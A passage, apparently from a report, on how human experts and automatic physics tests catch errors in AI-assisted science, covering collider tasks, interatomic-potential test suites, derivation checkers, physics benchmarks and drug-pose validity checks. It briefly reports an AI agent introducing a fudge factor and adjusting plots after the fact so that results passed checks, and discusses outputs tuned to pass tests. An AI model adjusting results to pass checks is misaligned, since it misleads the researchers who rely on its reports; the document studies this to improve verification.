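The agents usually got the shape of the distribution roughly right but often got the total wrong. In one task, Opus 4.7's average error was 0.04 in the shape but 11.3 in the numbers of events, so it predicted about 12 times the correct number. To get the total, an agent has to combine the size of the dataset, the particle's production rate, its decay probabilities and the share of events that survive the selection. A mistake in any of the first three changes every bin by the same factor, which leaves the shape intact.

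In the supervised runs, Claude wrote most of the code. The expert chose the next step, checked whether results were physically plausible, and judged whether a mismatch came from a bug or from the simplified detector model.

Comparing the supervised runs with those of agents working alone overstates the value of the physicists' judgment, because results in the supervised runs were checked against the published numbers during the work. The agents working alone could not see these numbers and had two and a half hours per task. Anyone who can see that a total is 12 times too large knows to look for an error. A fairer comparison would include a second group of agents with access to the published numbers but no expert.

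### Who chose, ran and interpreted the checks

Applying a check involves three jobs, and the records show who did each:

| Check | Chosen by | Run by | Interpreted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance and fixed-order limits | Schwartz | Claude | Schwartz and Claude |
| Review of Claude's calculations | Schwartz | GPT and Gemini, then Schwartz | Schwartz |
| Comparison with CLASS-PT | Nguyen | the agent | the agent for ten issues, Nguyen for the wrong structure |
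| Size of the galaxy spectra | Nguyen | Nguyen | Nguyen, then the agent |
| Origin of the number 0.27 | Nguyen | the agent | Nguyen |
| Supervised collider tasks | the expert | mostly Claude | the expert |

The AI agents ran most of the checks in the table, and ran them quickly, but people chose every one. An agent could trace a mismatch caused by one faulty line, but when the cause was a wrong assumption behind the whole program, it kept looking for a faulty line.

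The physicists could have chosen some of the checks in advance and written them down. Specialists already know the cross-checks used in the collider project, so listing them in the first prompt might have saved days. A standing rule could also require the agent to state where each new number comes from in the theory, which is the question that exposed the fudge factor. Such rules have limits because somebody still has to recognize when a case falls under them, as the ban on fudge factors showed.

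It is harder to see what rule would have suggested direction-dependent blurring. An instruction to test every symmetry the program assumes might have, since the program treated all directions alike and the redshift map does not. But a program like this relies on many symmetries, most of them valid, and somebody would have had to suspect this one.

### Errors that the experts missed

Schwartz missed the wrong formula at first, even though he had chosen the problem because he understood it. The version of his paper dated January 7, 2026 still contains a smaller error. It gives C as 3/2 times a sum over pairs of particles, with each pair counted once. Each pair contributes the product of the two particles' shares of the total momentum, times the squared sine of the angle between them.

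For three equal particles 120 degrees apart, each pair contributes 1/3 × 1/3 × 3/4, or 1/12. Three pairs make 1/4, so the formula gives C = 3/8. The correct value is 3/4, where the shoulder studied in the paper is located. For particles spread evenly in all directions, the formula gives 1/2 instead of 1. The factor in front should be 3, not 3/2. The paper's formulas for three particles and for soft radiation agree with the correct definition, so the error doesn't seem to affect the results, but it can be found in a minute by checking a special case.

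Supervisors can also miss errors that a colleague sees immediately. Tangermann (2026) reports in *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work* that the science communicator Paul Sutter presented AI-generated work to colleagues without realizing that it contained hallucinations, and one of them pointed this out.

In another case, an AI corrected experts' solutions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90% of them. When the organizers showed it the official solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that several of those solutions were wrong. Astra was right, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). Its corrected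 score was 49 out of 50.

One of the faulty solutions came from Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin. He now gives Astra one of his old papers to check each day, and it has comments on nearly all of them. The model chooses and runs the checks, and Karch decides whether it is right.

Physicists still need to check the errors that models report, because models raise false alarms. In November 2026, a widely shared analysis used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at several of them. The first concerned a claim that a simulation of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it and it was not an error. The analysis also alleged that a method for spreading an exploding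 star's momentum through the surrounding gas did not conserve momentum exactly, although its inventors had said it did. Durrett argues that many of the errors on the list are the AI's own, and that experts could recognize them quickly.

A check that only accepts or rejects proofs can discard a useful idea, even when it is right to reject the proof. The physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi asked Claude for help after being stuck for about two years on a problem about how disordered materials suddenly become rigid. Claude's first proof had many errors, but they thought its approach was promising and used it to find a surprisingly simple solution, according to Lee (2026), in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*.

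### How far the evidence goes

The accounts by Schwartz and Nguyen are good evidence that these errors occur and that an expert can find them, but much weaker evidence of how often either happens. Each describes one supervisor and one problem, with no comparable unsupervised project. They also include only the errors somebody noticed, so we can't calculate a detection rate from them.

Nguyen stepped in only after several sessions without progress, so the record contains many more chances for the physicist to be right than to be wrong. Nguyen saw no case in which a supervisor's intuition misled the project, but attributes this to how the cases were selected. Nguyen now thinks a person should review the work after five to ten sessions without improvement, which would have ended the search around session 30 instead of session 56.

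The count of issues is less reliable than it looks. The development log recorded each fix but not who proposed it, so Nguyen had to rely partly on memory. The main text includes the h³ error among the two that Nguyen helped to solve, while the appendix credits that fix to the agent and lists a different error in its place. The appendix also reaches ten autonomous cases only by counting the introduction of the fudge factor, which was a new error and not a solution.

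Schwartz picked a problem whose outcome he could judge, so his supervision looks more effective than it might be on an open question. Both projects met the previous section's conditions for reliable intuition unusually well, because the physics was established and feedback came within minutes or days.

Models have also improved a great deal since. In December 2025, no leading model could produce Schwartz's paper from one prompt. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra was solving the problems collected by Chandra and colleagues from one prompt each, at an average cost of less than $3. These problems are smaller than a paper, but many of them require the same kind of work, such as adapting a published method to a new case without copying the parts that no longer apply. A month later, Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) reported results by Claude Fable 5.2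 that go beyond adapting known methods. A current model may well test scale invariance or a fixed-order limit without being prompted.

Physicists who use the newer models now describe a different role for experts. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a worthwhile question and put it in a form that can be calculated. They think people are still needed for those steps. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes using Claude to apply a set of tools for exact calculation to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections Claude found were often technically correct but of little scientific interest until specialists in each field steered the work toward questions that mattered to them.

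## Collections of automatic physics tests

In the projects Schwartz and Nguyen supervised, a physicist had to choose each check. If experts could choose the checks once for a whole class of results, software could apply them to every later result. Hänseroth and Dreßler's set of fourteen tests for interatomic potentials is the strongest case so far.

Developers usually judge a potential by reference tests, which compare its energies and forces with quantum-mechanical calculations. Those calculations are approximate, and the potential may have been trained on the same ones. Hänseroth and Dreßler's tests need no reference calculations because they check properties that the true energy of a set of atoms has in every material. Each test's correct result is therefore an exact number, usually 0 or 1.

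### One test from each family

The tests belong to four families: symmetry, self-consistency, thermal equilibrium and smoothness.

The symmetry tests change the description of the atoms in ways that must not affect the physics, such as rotating them all or swapping two identical ones. To test mirror symmetry, the program builds a small, lopsided crystal and uses the model to calculate its stress, the force per unit area on the sides of the crystal's cell. It then moves every atom to the opposite side of the cell's center, which is equivalent to mirroring the crystal and rotating it, and calculates the stress again. The two results must be equal. The deviation is the percentage by which each result differs from their average, so results of 100.2 and 99.8 give a deviation of 0.2%. A model that fails this test can make the cell of a simulated crystal slowly tilt. Averaging the two stresses removes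 the error but doubles the computation.

The self-consistency tests compare quantities that must agree if they all come from one energy function. In one test, the program pushes an atom a tiny distance in some direction and records how the force on another atom changes. It then pushes the second atom and records the change in the force on the first. The two changes must be equal per unit of distance. They were unequal for the earlier body on a spring with a sideways force. This test catches the same fault as measuring the work around a closed path, but takes only four force calculations per pair.

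For the thermal tests, the program runs a short simulation. One test measures the temperature in two ways. The usual way is from the speeds of the atoms. The other uses only the forces and how quickly they change with position:

k_B T = ⟨F²⟩ / ⟨curvature⟩

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy, and the angle brackets are averages over the run. For a body on a spring of stiffness k, the force is −kx and the curvature is k, so the formula gives k⟨x²⟩, twice the average energy stored in the spring. At equilibrium, k⟨x²⟩ equals k_B T. The program simulates 13 atoms at 30 kelvin for about a picosecond and divides one temperature by the other. The ratio should be 1, but in such a short run it is slightly off even with a perfect potential.

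The smoothness family has one test, based on the bond-stretching method of Liu, Qu and colleagues. The program takes the two closest atoms in a cluster, presses them together and then pulls them apart in 81 steps. The force between them should change from pushing to pulling once, and the energy should have one minimum. Extra reversals, extra minima and sudden jumps in the force add to the deviation.

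### Combining the tests into one score

Hänseroth and Dreßler turn each deviation d into a score between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−d/λ)

Each test has a fixed scale λ. A potential scores 1 if it has no deviation, 0.37 if its deviation equals λ, and 0.05 if its deviation is 3λ. In the mirror test λ is 0.001, or 0.1%, so the 0.2% deviation in the example gives a score of 0.14.

The overall score is the geometric mean, which for fourteen tests is the fourteenth root of the product of the scores. If a potential scores 1 on thirteen tests and one millionth on the other, the ordinary average is 0.93, but the geometric mean is 0.37. The geometric mean suits simulations because one serious fault can ruin a run no matter how well the model does on everything else.

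### Scores for 64 models

Hänseroth and Dreßler tested 64 potentials whose developers all report small errors on ordinary test data. Overall scores ranged from 0.95 to 0.01. The tests used ten chemical elements and took about two minutes per element for a typical model on one workstation.

The table gives the scores on the tests described above and on a rotation test. The first row is the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple textbook formula used as a control.

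| Potential | Rotation | Mirror | Push and response | Two temperatures | Smoothness | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lennard-Jones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| MACE-MP-0 (large) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| eSEN, trained on MPTrj | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Orb v3, conservative | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
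| Orb v3, direct forces | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

MACE's architecture guarantees rotational and mirror symmetry. PET and Orb have to learn rotational symmetry from data, and they fail the rotation test. eSEN has built-in rotational symmetry but not mirror symmetry. Some other models without built-in mirror symmetry learned it almost perfectly in training, so a model's architecture isn't enough to predict its test results.

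The two Orb models share most of their network, but computing the forces from the energy raises the push-and-response score from 0.13 to 0.42. With forces computed this way, the score would be 1 in exact arithmetic, so the remaining gap is probably due to rounding.

The temperature test barely distinguishes the models, because most of the differences come from random variation in a short run. Running a simulation backward doesn't distinguish them well either, because the usual time-stepping method retraces its path for any force that depends only on the atoms' positions, even one that doesn't conserve energy. The backward test therefore mainly detects hidden memory or randomness in the software.

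No learned model matched the control on one symmetry test. After a cluster has settled at its lowest energy, turning the whole cluster slightly should meet no resistance. The best model scored 0.86, and the median score was 0.61. Hänseroth and Dreßler therefore recommend extra checks before anyone uses such models to calculate vibrations.

### The version with the lowest force error

Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned a small MACE model, meaning they trained it further on data from one material. The data were 572 quantum calculations of molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms. They used three methods. The first adjusted all of the network's parameters. The second, LoRA, left those parameters unchanged and trained small additions to the network. The third trained on the new data together with some of the original, more varied data.

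As they were trained to do, all three versions reproduced the energy barrier that a sulfur atom has to cross to jump into a gap. The researchers then simulated a different material, a crystal of eight-atom sulfur rings, at 300 kelvin.

| Version | Force error, meV per ångström | Overall score | Simulation of the sulfur crystal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | higher than the other three | 0.91 | completed 10,000 steps |
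| All numbers adjusted | 55 | 0.04 | broke down at step 140 |
| LoRA | 60 | 0.88 | completed 10,000 steps |
| Original data included | 151 | 0.99 | completed 10,000 steps |

The version with the lowest force error heated the crystal to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and returned non-numeric positions at step 140. It still passed the tests of rotation, mirror symmetry and energy conservation, because MACE's structure guarantees these properties. It failed others, including one that checks whether three atoms stop interacting as a group when one moves far away. Nothing in the narrow training data constrained that behavior.

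The force errors were measured on the same kind of data used for training, so they could not reveal this damage. Simulating the sulfur crystal revealed it after 140 steps, with fewer force calculations than the few thousand the tests needed. But someone had to think of trying that crystal, and the tests don't depend on such a guess. These results come from one experiment with one base model, and single tests were less reliable than the overall score. For example, the LoRA version had the worst smoothness score of the four, 0.20, but ran normally.

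### Human choices inside the tests

The Lennard-Jones potential scores 0.99, yet Hänseroth and Dreßler call it a poor description of any real material. A potential can be perfectly consistent and still give the wrong energies, so developers also need reference tests.

The scores also depend on choices that physics does not determine, such as the scale λ. In the rotation test, λ is 1 meV for energy and 1 meV per ångström for force. If rotating a cluster changes the energy by 14 meV and the forces by 14 meV per ångström, the score is about 10⁻¹². Yet the successful fine-tuned versions had ordinary force errors of 60 and 151 meV per ångström. A fault too small to matter in many simulations can therefore get close to the lowest possible score.

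Hänseroth and Dreßler also raise any score below 10⁻¹² to that value so that a single zero doesn't make the whole product zero. PET-OAM-XL's overall score of 0.11 depends heavily on this minimum. With a minimum of 10⁻⁶, the same results would give 0.29, and with an ordinary average they give 0.75.

People also chose the test structures, which are small clusters and crystals, each made of a single element. The ten elements used include carbon, silicon and sulfur but not hydrogen, oxygen or iron, so the published scores are only indirect evidence about water or steel. Users can supply their own structures, but they then need to know which ones matter.

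The models are also hard to compare because they differ in numerical precision. The 14 that can calculate with about 16 digits have a median score of 0.91, while the other 50, which use about 7 digits, have a median of 0.71. All 14 belong to two families, MACE and DPA, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from precision and how much from design.

These choices affect the models' ranking more than the diagnosis of their faults. Anyone can read the fourteen scores separately, see that eSEN has a problem with mirror images, and decide whether it matters for their work. Fu and colleagues, for example, found that eSEN predicted thermal conductivity well.

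### Exact constraints on density functionals

Physicists have previously judged approximations against lists of exact conditions. Density-functional theory, the source of most training data for interatomic potentials, calculates the energy of electrons from their density. No practical formula is known for one part of that energy, exchange and correlation, but physicists have proved many conditions that the true formula must meet. For example, if the density is the same everywhere, the formula must give the known energy of a uniform electron gas.

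In 1996 John Perdew, Kieron Burke and Matthias Ernzerhof designed an approximation called PBE to satisfy a few of these conditions. SCAN, which Jianwei Sun, Adrienn Ruzsinszky and Perdew published in 2015, satisfies all seventeen that were known to apply to formulas of its type. Hänseroth and Dreßler want their tests to serve the same purpose for interatomic potentials.

A list of exact conditions can also leave choices open. SCAN's seventeen conditions narrowed the choice of formula but did not settle it, so its developers set the remaining numbers using systems with well-known energies, such as noble gas atoms.

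### Automatic checks of theories and derivations

Nobody has a comparable list for derivations in general, but some branches of physics have partial ones. *fieldsmith* (Mirkov, 2026) describes a program for classical field theory, which covers electromagnetism and similar theories without quantum effects. The user enters a Lagrangian, a single expression from which a field's equations follow. The program derives those equations, tests proposed symmetries and conserved quantities, finds how waves travel, and counts the independent ways the field can vary.

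The count uses a standard formula:

n = ½(2N − 2N₁ − N₂)

N is the number of field components. N₁ is the number of constraints that come from a freedom to describe the same physics in different ways, and N₂ is the number of other constraints. The electromagnetic field has four components, with N₁ = 2 and N₂ = 0, so n = 2, which corresponds to the two polarizations of light. If the photon is given a mass, the constraints change type, so N₁ = 0 and N₂ = 2, and n rises to 3.

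Suppose an AI proposes a new theory of light and says it has only the usual two polarizations. A program that counts the theory's polarizations would refute that statement within seconds if it found three. But the count doesn't show whether the third polarization is a mistake, since a theory of massive photons is also consistent. Mirkov recommends the count as a "first diagnostic" for unfamiliar theories but says it does not prove them consistent.

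Automatic checks can be faulty too. In an early version of the program, two examples tested a symmetry by relabeling an expression in a way that left it unchanged, so the test could never fail. Another routine accepted formulas that contained extra terms. Mirkov now includes cases that the program must reject. The program also stops with an error when given a theory it can't handle, which is safer than returning a result that may be wrong.

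*DualityCert* (2026) applies the same approach to Seiberg duality, the claim that two different quantum theories behave identically at low energies. Proof software can't yet express this claim, and the original evidence for it consisted of consistency checks, such as whether certain charges agree in the two theories. Experts in the field had already agreed on the list of checks, and software can run many of them. *DualityCert* uses these to decide whether to accept a language model's repair of a broken claim.

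*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) uses fixed rules to check the arithmetic and units of each step in a solution to an ordinary physics problem, and a neural network to judge whether the step makes sense. The rules don't detect errors such as using the speed before a collision where the solution needs the speed after it.

*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) found that a checker must calculate the quantity it certifies rather than accept the model's figure. Suppose a model designs an engine and states an efficiency of 40%, where thermodynamics allows at most 50%. A checker that compares only those two numbers will pass the design, even if the engine as described would have to reach 60%.

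### Whether language models choose the checks themselves

The lack of a complete list of checks would matter less if language models reliably chose good ones. *PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use physical principles in this way. Its 380 problems have short solutions for anyone who sees the right principle, which is usually a symmetry but sometimes units, a limit or a conservation law.

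In one problem, identical resistors form a square grid of 25 points. One corner is at 0 volts, the opposite corner is at V, and a third corner is at V/2. The grid is symmetric about the diagonal through the third corner, so every point on that diagonal must be at V/2. Without using this symmetry, a solver has to find 22 unknown voltages.

The models answered each problem with and without a hint, such as a suggestion to consider the symmetries of the system. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the seven models.

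| Model | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 35.3 | 35.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 28.4 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.1 | 22.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.9 | 11.6 |

The seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than o4-mini-high on most types of problem. Results varied a lot with the principle tested. On 20 problems that required using units and ignoring small effects, Gemini solved 19 without a hint and o4-mini-high solved 16. On 20 problems about symmetry and conservation in quantum systems, Gemini solved 6 and o4-mini-high solved 2.

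Xu and colleagues suggest that the models often identify a relevant principle but apply it wrongly, which would explain why hints helped so little. The hints were also vague, much like the general prompt that failed to help Nguyen's agent. They instructed the model to look for symmetries but didn't specify which one.

The scores are an imperfect measure of whether a model used the principle. Many problems ask for every correct option in a long list, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A model can also reach the official answer by a bad argument. In a problem about a row of 100 quantum spins, GPT-4.1 gave the official answer after a hint, but relied on a symmetry that a row with two ends doesn't have.

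The official answer to that problem also seems wrong. According to it, a certain quantity stays equal at two places because the laws governing the spins also hold backward in time. The quantity changes sign when time is reversed, as a velocity does, and it starts at zero, but the symmetry doesn't keep it there. By the same argument, a pendulum released from rest would never move. The quantity's calculated initial rate of change isn't zero, and no other symmetry makes the two places equivalent. The answer from o4-mini-high, which Xu and colleagues present as a failure to see the symmetry, therefore looks correct.

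All seven models date from early 2025, and current ones solve much harder problems. A more recent study, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026), gave 15 models 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. The models wrote programs and, in separate trials, tests. A test counted as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones prepared for it.

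Models that were good at writing programs were not always good at writing tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs, 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest share of successful tests, 82.6%, and 82.4% of its programs were correct.

Hamdi and colleagues also let six models work as agents that could run and revise their code. In one setup, the researchers instructed the agents to write tests, run them and fix whatever failed. The agents submitted 501 programs in this setup, and 146 (29%) were wrong.

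To find out why, the group analyzed these failures together with 103 from a second setup. In 73% of the 249 runs, the agent's tests did not cover enough cases. In 70%, the agent relied on generic consistency checks, which many wrong programs also pass. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the program. The categories overlap, and the three language models that assigned them fully agreed on only 104 runs. The group analyzed only failures, and agents that succeeded may have relied on generic checks just as often, so these figures don't show that such checks caused the errors.

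The best results came from pairs of agents in which one wrote the program and the other tested it without seeing the code. When a task counted as solved only if all three attempts succeeded, the best pair scored 88.8%, and the best agent working alone scored 78.8%. But the pairs combined Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, neither of which was among the six models that worked alone, so stronger models could explain some or all of the gain.

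*Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning* (2026) shows the effect of physics tests more clearly by comparing them with a general instruction to double-check. On questions about materials, models given only that instruction repaired 29 out of 542 answers and spoiled 34. When the models instead received the results of specific tests of physical consistency, their answers improved significantly and none got worse.

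### What a written list of tests requires

The tests for interatomic potentials work without an expert because three conditions hold. The first is that the object being tested is well defined. A potential is a function that takes positions and returns an energy, so software can rotate the atoms, move them and rerun the model as many times as needed. A derivation, by contrast, is text, so somebody has to identify its inputs, its result and the meaning of each symbol before a program can test it.

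The second condition is a set of exact identities. Every correct potential gives the same energy after a rotation, so any difference beyond rounding is an error. By contrast, real air departs slightly from the balances that meteorologists use to check forecasts, so a forecast that departs from them isn't necessarily wrong.

The third is a known domain. The rotation test assumes that nothing outside the cluster acts on the atoms. In an electric field, turning a molecule can change its energy, so a correct model can fail the test. Hänseroth and Dreßler can rule out such a field in advance because they build the test structures themselves.

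The gluon formula met the first two conditions because it gives a number for any allowed set of momenta and physicists had a list of exact relations to test it against. The domain was still a risk, because nobody had written down the exception to the old rule that such amplitudes are zero.

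## Results that were made to pass the check

Once a list of tests is public, developers can train or adjust a model until it passes them. This may improve the model, but passing is then weaker evidence that its output is right.

In the original example, 400 of 1,000 results were wrong, as were about 25% of those that passed the check. Suppose a developer now removes the signs that the check looks for without correcting the mistakes behind them, so the detection rate falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The check then rejects only 20 of the wrong results, along with the same 12 correct ones. By the pass formula, 380 of the 968 results that pass are wrong, or about 39%, compared with 40% without any check.

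The check's detection rate depends on the kinds of errors in the results, so a rate measured on one generation of models may not apply to the next, even though the check hasn't changed.

### Built in, trained in or adjusted afterward

A model automatically passes a check on any property that is built into it. For example, a potential that computes forces as the slope of an energy passes the closed-path test however bad its energies are. Hänseroth and Dreßler call tests of such properties "correctness gates". A failure points to a bug or a rounding problem, and a pass shows only that the code works.

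With a trained-in constraint, the developer penalizes violations during training, but the finished model can still break the law. Passing the check on familiar inputs shows little more than that the training worked, whereas passing on inputs unlike the training data shows that the model has learned the law at least well enough to follow it there. Training can also produce a pass by accident. For example, weather models trained to minimize squared error give forecasts that are closer to balance than the real atmosphere is.

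A person or program can adjust a result after the fact until it passes, as Claude did with the plots in Schwartz's project. The pass is stronger evidence when few numbers could be adjusted and they had to meet many conditions. One adjustable number can always be made to match one target if its effect is large enough, but if it has to match nine, the other eight can still fail. Even nine matches can be misleading if the results were already close to the targets before the adjustment, as with the factor of 0.27 in Nguyen's project.

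### Drug poses that chemistry doesn't allow

Research on drug molecules shows a check before and after developers optimize for it. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Docking software predicts the drug's pose, which is its position and shape in the pocket. Researchers usually count a pose as accurate if its atoms are, on a root-mean-square average, within 2 ångströms of their measured positions. A pose can meet that standard and still contain a bent ring or an atom that overlaps the protein.

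Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, introduced a set of automatic tests for such faults. Among other things, a valid pose must meet these conditions:

- Bond lengths and angles are no more than 25% outside their normal ranges.
- The atoms of a flat ring are within 0.25 ångström of a common plane.
- Atoms of the drug and the protein are separated by more than 75% of the sum of their radii.
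- The drug's energy is at most 100 times the average for 50 relaxed shapes of the same molecule.

The group kept false alarms rare by choosing limits that almost all measured structures pass. For the energy test, earlier researchers had used a maximum ratio of 7, which about 5% of measured drugs exceed. The group raised the maximum to 100, so the test rejects only one measured structure in each of its two datasets.

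The table gives results for three of the five neural networks tested and for two older programs, Gold and AutoDock Vina. The test set is established and overlaps heavily with the networks' training data.

| Method | Accurate | Accurate and valid |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDock (network) | 72% | 47% |
| TankBind (network) | 59% | 5.9% |
| Uni-Mol (network) | 45% | 12% |
| Gold | 67% | 64% |
| AutoDock Vina | 58% | 56% |

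DiffDock looks best on accuracy alone, but it falls behind the older programs Gold and Vina once poses must also be valid. On 308 newer complexes that no network had seen in training, 12% of DiffDock's poses were both accurate and valid, compared with 55% for Gold and 58% for Vina.

The tests revealed so much because the developers had never checked the networks' outputs for physical plausibility. Older programs such as Gold and Vina penalize overlaps with the protein and rotate a drug only around bonds that can turn. These rotations keep bond lengths normal, so passing the bond-length test shows little about those programs.

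Buttenschoen and colleagues also adjusted the poses afterward using a conventional force field, a set of formulas for the forces between atoms. They moved each drug to a lower energy while keeping the protein fixed. This made many more of the networks' poses valid and some more accurate. One Uni-Mol pose was 2.0 ångströms from the measured structure before the adjustment and 1.1 after. DiffDock was still the best of the networks, but it remained behind the older programs.

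### Steering a model toward valid poses

Newer systems such as AlphaFold 3 and the open-source Boltz models predict the structures of the protein and the drug together, which is called co-folding. They start with atoms in random positions and remove the randomness over many steps. At each step, Boltz can also push the atoms away from clashes, distorted bonds and mirror-image versions of the drug, and favor the more valid of several candidate structures.

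*AtomSteer* (Cai, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) compared Boltz-2 with and without steering on 301 targets from the PoseBusters benchmark and 1,103 from StereoBench, a set of drugs that contain a certain type of double bond. The last column can be calculated from the others if all the percentages refer to the model's top-ranked poses.

| Test set and version | Valid | Accurate | Both | Inaccurate among valid poses |
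|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoseBusters, no steering | 79.1% | 83.7% | 66.1% | 16% |
| PoseBusters, steering | 99.3% | 84.1% | 83.4% | 16% |
| StereoBench, no steering | 51.0% | 63.2% | 35.7% | 30% |
| StereoBench, steering | 91.7% | 64.5% | 59.7% | 35% |

Steering greatly increased the share of valid poses but barely increased the share of accurate ones. Without steering, the validity check rejected 58% of the inaccurate poses on StereoBench and 44% of the accurate ones. With steering, it rejected only 10% and 7%. Passing the check lowered the chance that a pose was inaccurate from 37% to 30% before steering, but hardly changed it afterward.

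On the PoseBusters targets, a pass was no evidence of accuracy even without steering, because about 16% of poses were inaccurate both overall and among the valid ones. Steering therefore did not make a pass less informative about accuracy there, and it was a large benefit to anyone who needs a pose that is both accurate and valid.

Cai and colleagues also measured the twist angles of double bonds, which Boltz's steering had not improved. The groups attached to a double bond can be on the same side or on opposite sides, and the bond resists twisting between the two arrangements. With most of the steering methods tested, more than 99% of poses had the groups on the correct side. But the share of drugs whose double bonds were all within 10 degrees of the measured angle was 59.6% without steering and 59.5% with Boltz's steering. AtomSteer, the group's own method, raised the share to 79.1%, but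 it corrects these bonds directly, so the angle can no longer serve as an independent check on it.

*Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows an even clearer separation between validity and accuracy. Its method makes small corrections during the last 40 of Boltz-2's 200 steps, moving clashing atoms apart and restoring the drug's normal shape. On 164 complexes, the share of targets with a valid structure among five attempts rose from 50% to 100%, but the share of drugs placed within 2 ångströms of the correct position stayed at 62.1%. Across five test sets and two models, validity always reached 100%, and the share of accurately placed drugs never changed by more than 0.7 percentage points.

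The timing of the corrections matters. On targets where Boltz-2 had produced invalid structures, a single correction after the last step made only 22% valid. Repeating it raised this to 90% but slightly damaged the overall structure. When corrections were made during generation, the model undid about 92% of each one at the next step, but the remainder accumulated. By the end, the overlap between molecules in its predictions before correction had fallen by 80%.

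Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues warn that their validity tests are not "a general certificate of physical realism." In one case they describe, Boltz's ordinary steering led all five attempts to the same pose, which was physically clean but wrong. Without steering, the five poses differed, which could have alerted a user.

### Altering the pocket so the drug should leave

A more demanding test changes the protein so that the drug should no longer bind. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) did this with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positive charges in the enzyme's binding pocket help hold it in place.

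The group replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. One version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, to remove the side chains that hold ATP. Another used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid, to fill the pocket. A third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. In a separate test, the group left the protein unchanged and replaced ATP's negatively charged groups with positively charged ones.

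The researchers ran physics-based simulations of the drug entering and leaving the pocket to find out what should happen. They compared these with predictions by AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

| Change | Simulated chance that ATP stays bound | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | all four put ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine | 42% | all four kept nearly the same pose |
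| Phenylalanine | 0% | RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 kept ATP fully in the pocket; the other two moved it somewhat |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | all four kept ATP in the pocket |
| Positively charged ATP | 0% | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly moved it out at the highest charge; the other two hardly moved it |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, since the simulations suggest that ATP would still bind fairly often. The other rows are stronger evidence against them. The simulations are approximate too, but a large charged molecule seems very unlikely to stay in a pocket full of bulky side chains.

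With positively charged ATP, Masters and colleagues saw no clashes or unrealistic shapes in any of the predictions, so a validity check would probably pass poses that the simulations rule out. In the filled pocket, several predictions contained overlapping atoms. Steering is designed to remove such overlaps, but it could do so without moving the drug out of the pocket, and the user would lose the only visible warning. The group ran the models with default settings and did not test whether this happens.

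They also altered the pockets of 285 other complexes and had AlphaFold 3 predict the resulting structures. With the original pockets, 78% of its high-confidence poses were accurate. With the altered pockets, between 42% and 52% still matched the original pose, depending on the type of change. Part of the reason may be that these models first look up related proteins. That search probably finds the same proteins after a few amino acids are changed, so much of the input stays the same.

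*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* found similar behavior in whole proteins. AlphaFold 3's predicted structures changed little, and its ranking score stayed high, until about 40% of the sequence was mutated.

This insensitivity is a particular problem when people use such a model to judge new protein designs. Design software can produce thousands of candidates, and keeping those with the best scores also selects for errors the model misses. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) reports that prediction models often rank failed designs highly. It suggests including examples that should not bind when generating designs.

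### Evidence that the models have learned some physics

Newer tests of Boltz-2 are more mixed. Bret and colleagues found that it outperformed every other scoring method they tried at picking out the molecules that bind from a difficult set of candidates. But its classification often stayed the same after key mutations in the binding pocket, and sometimes after they swapped in a different protein.

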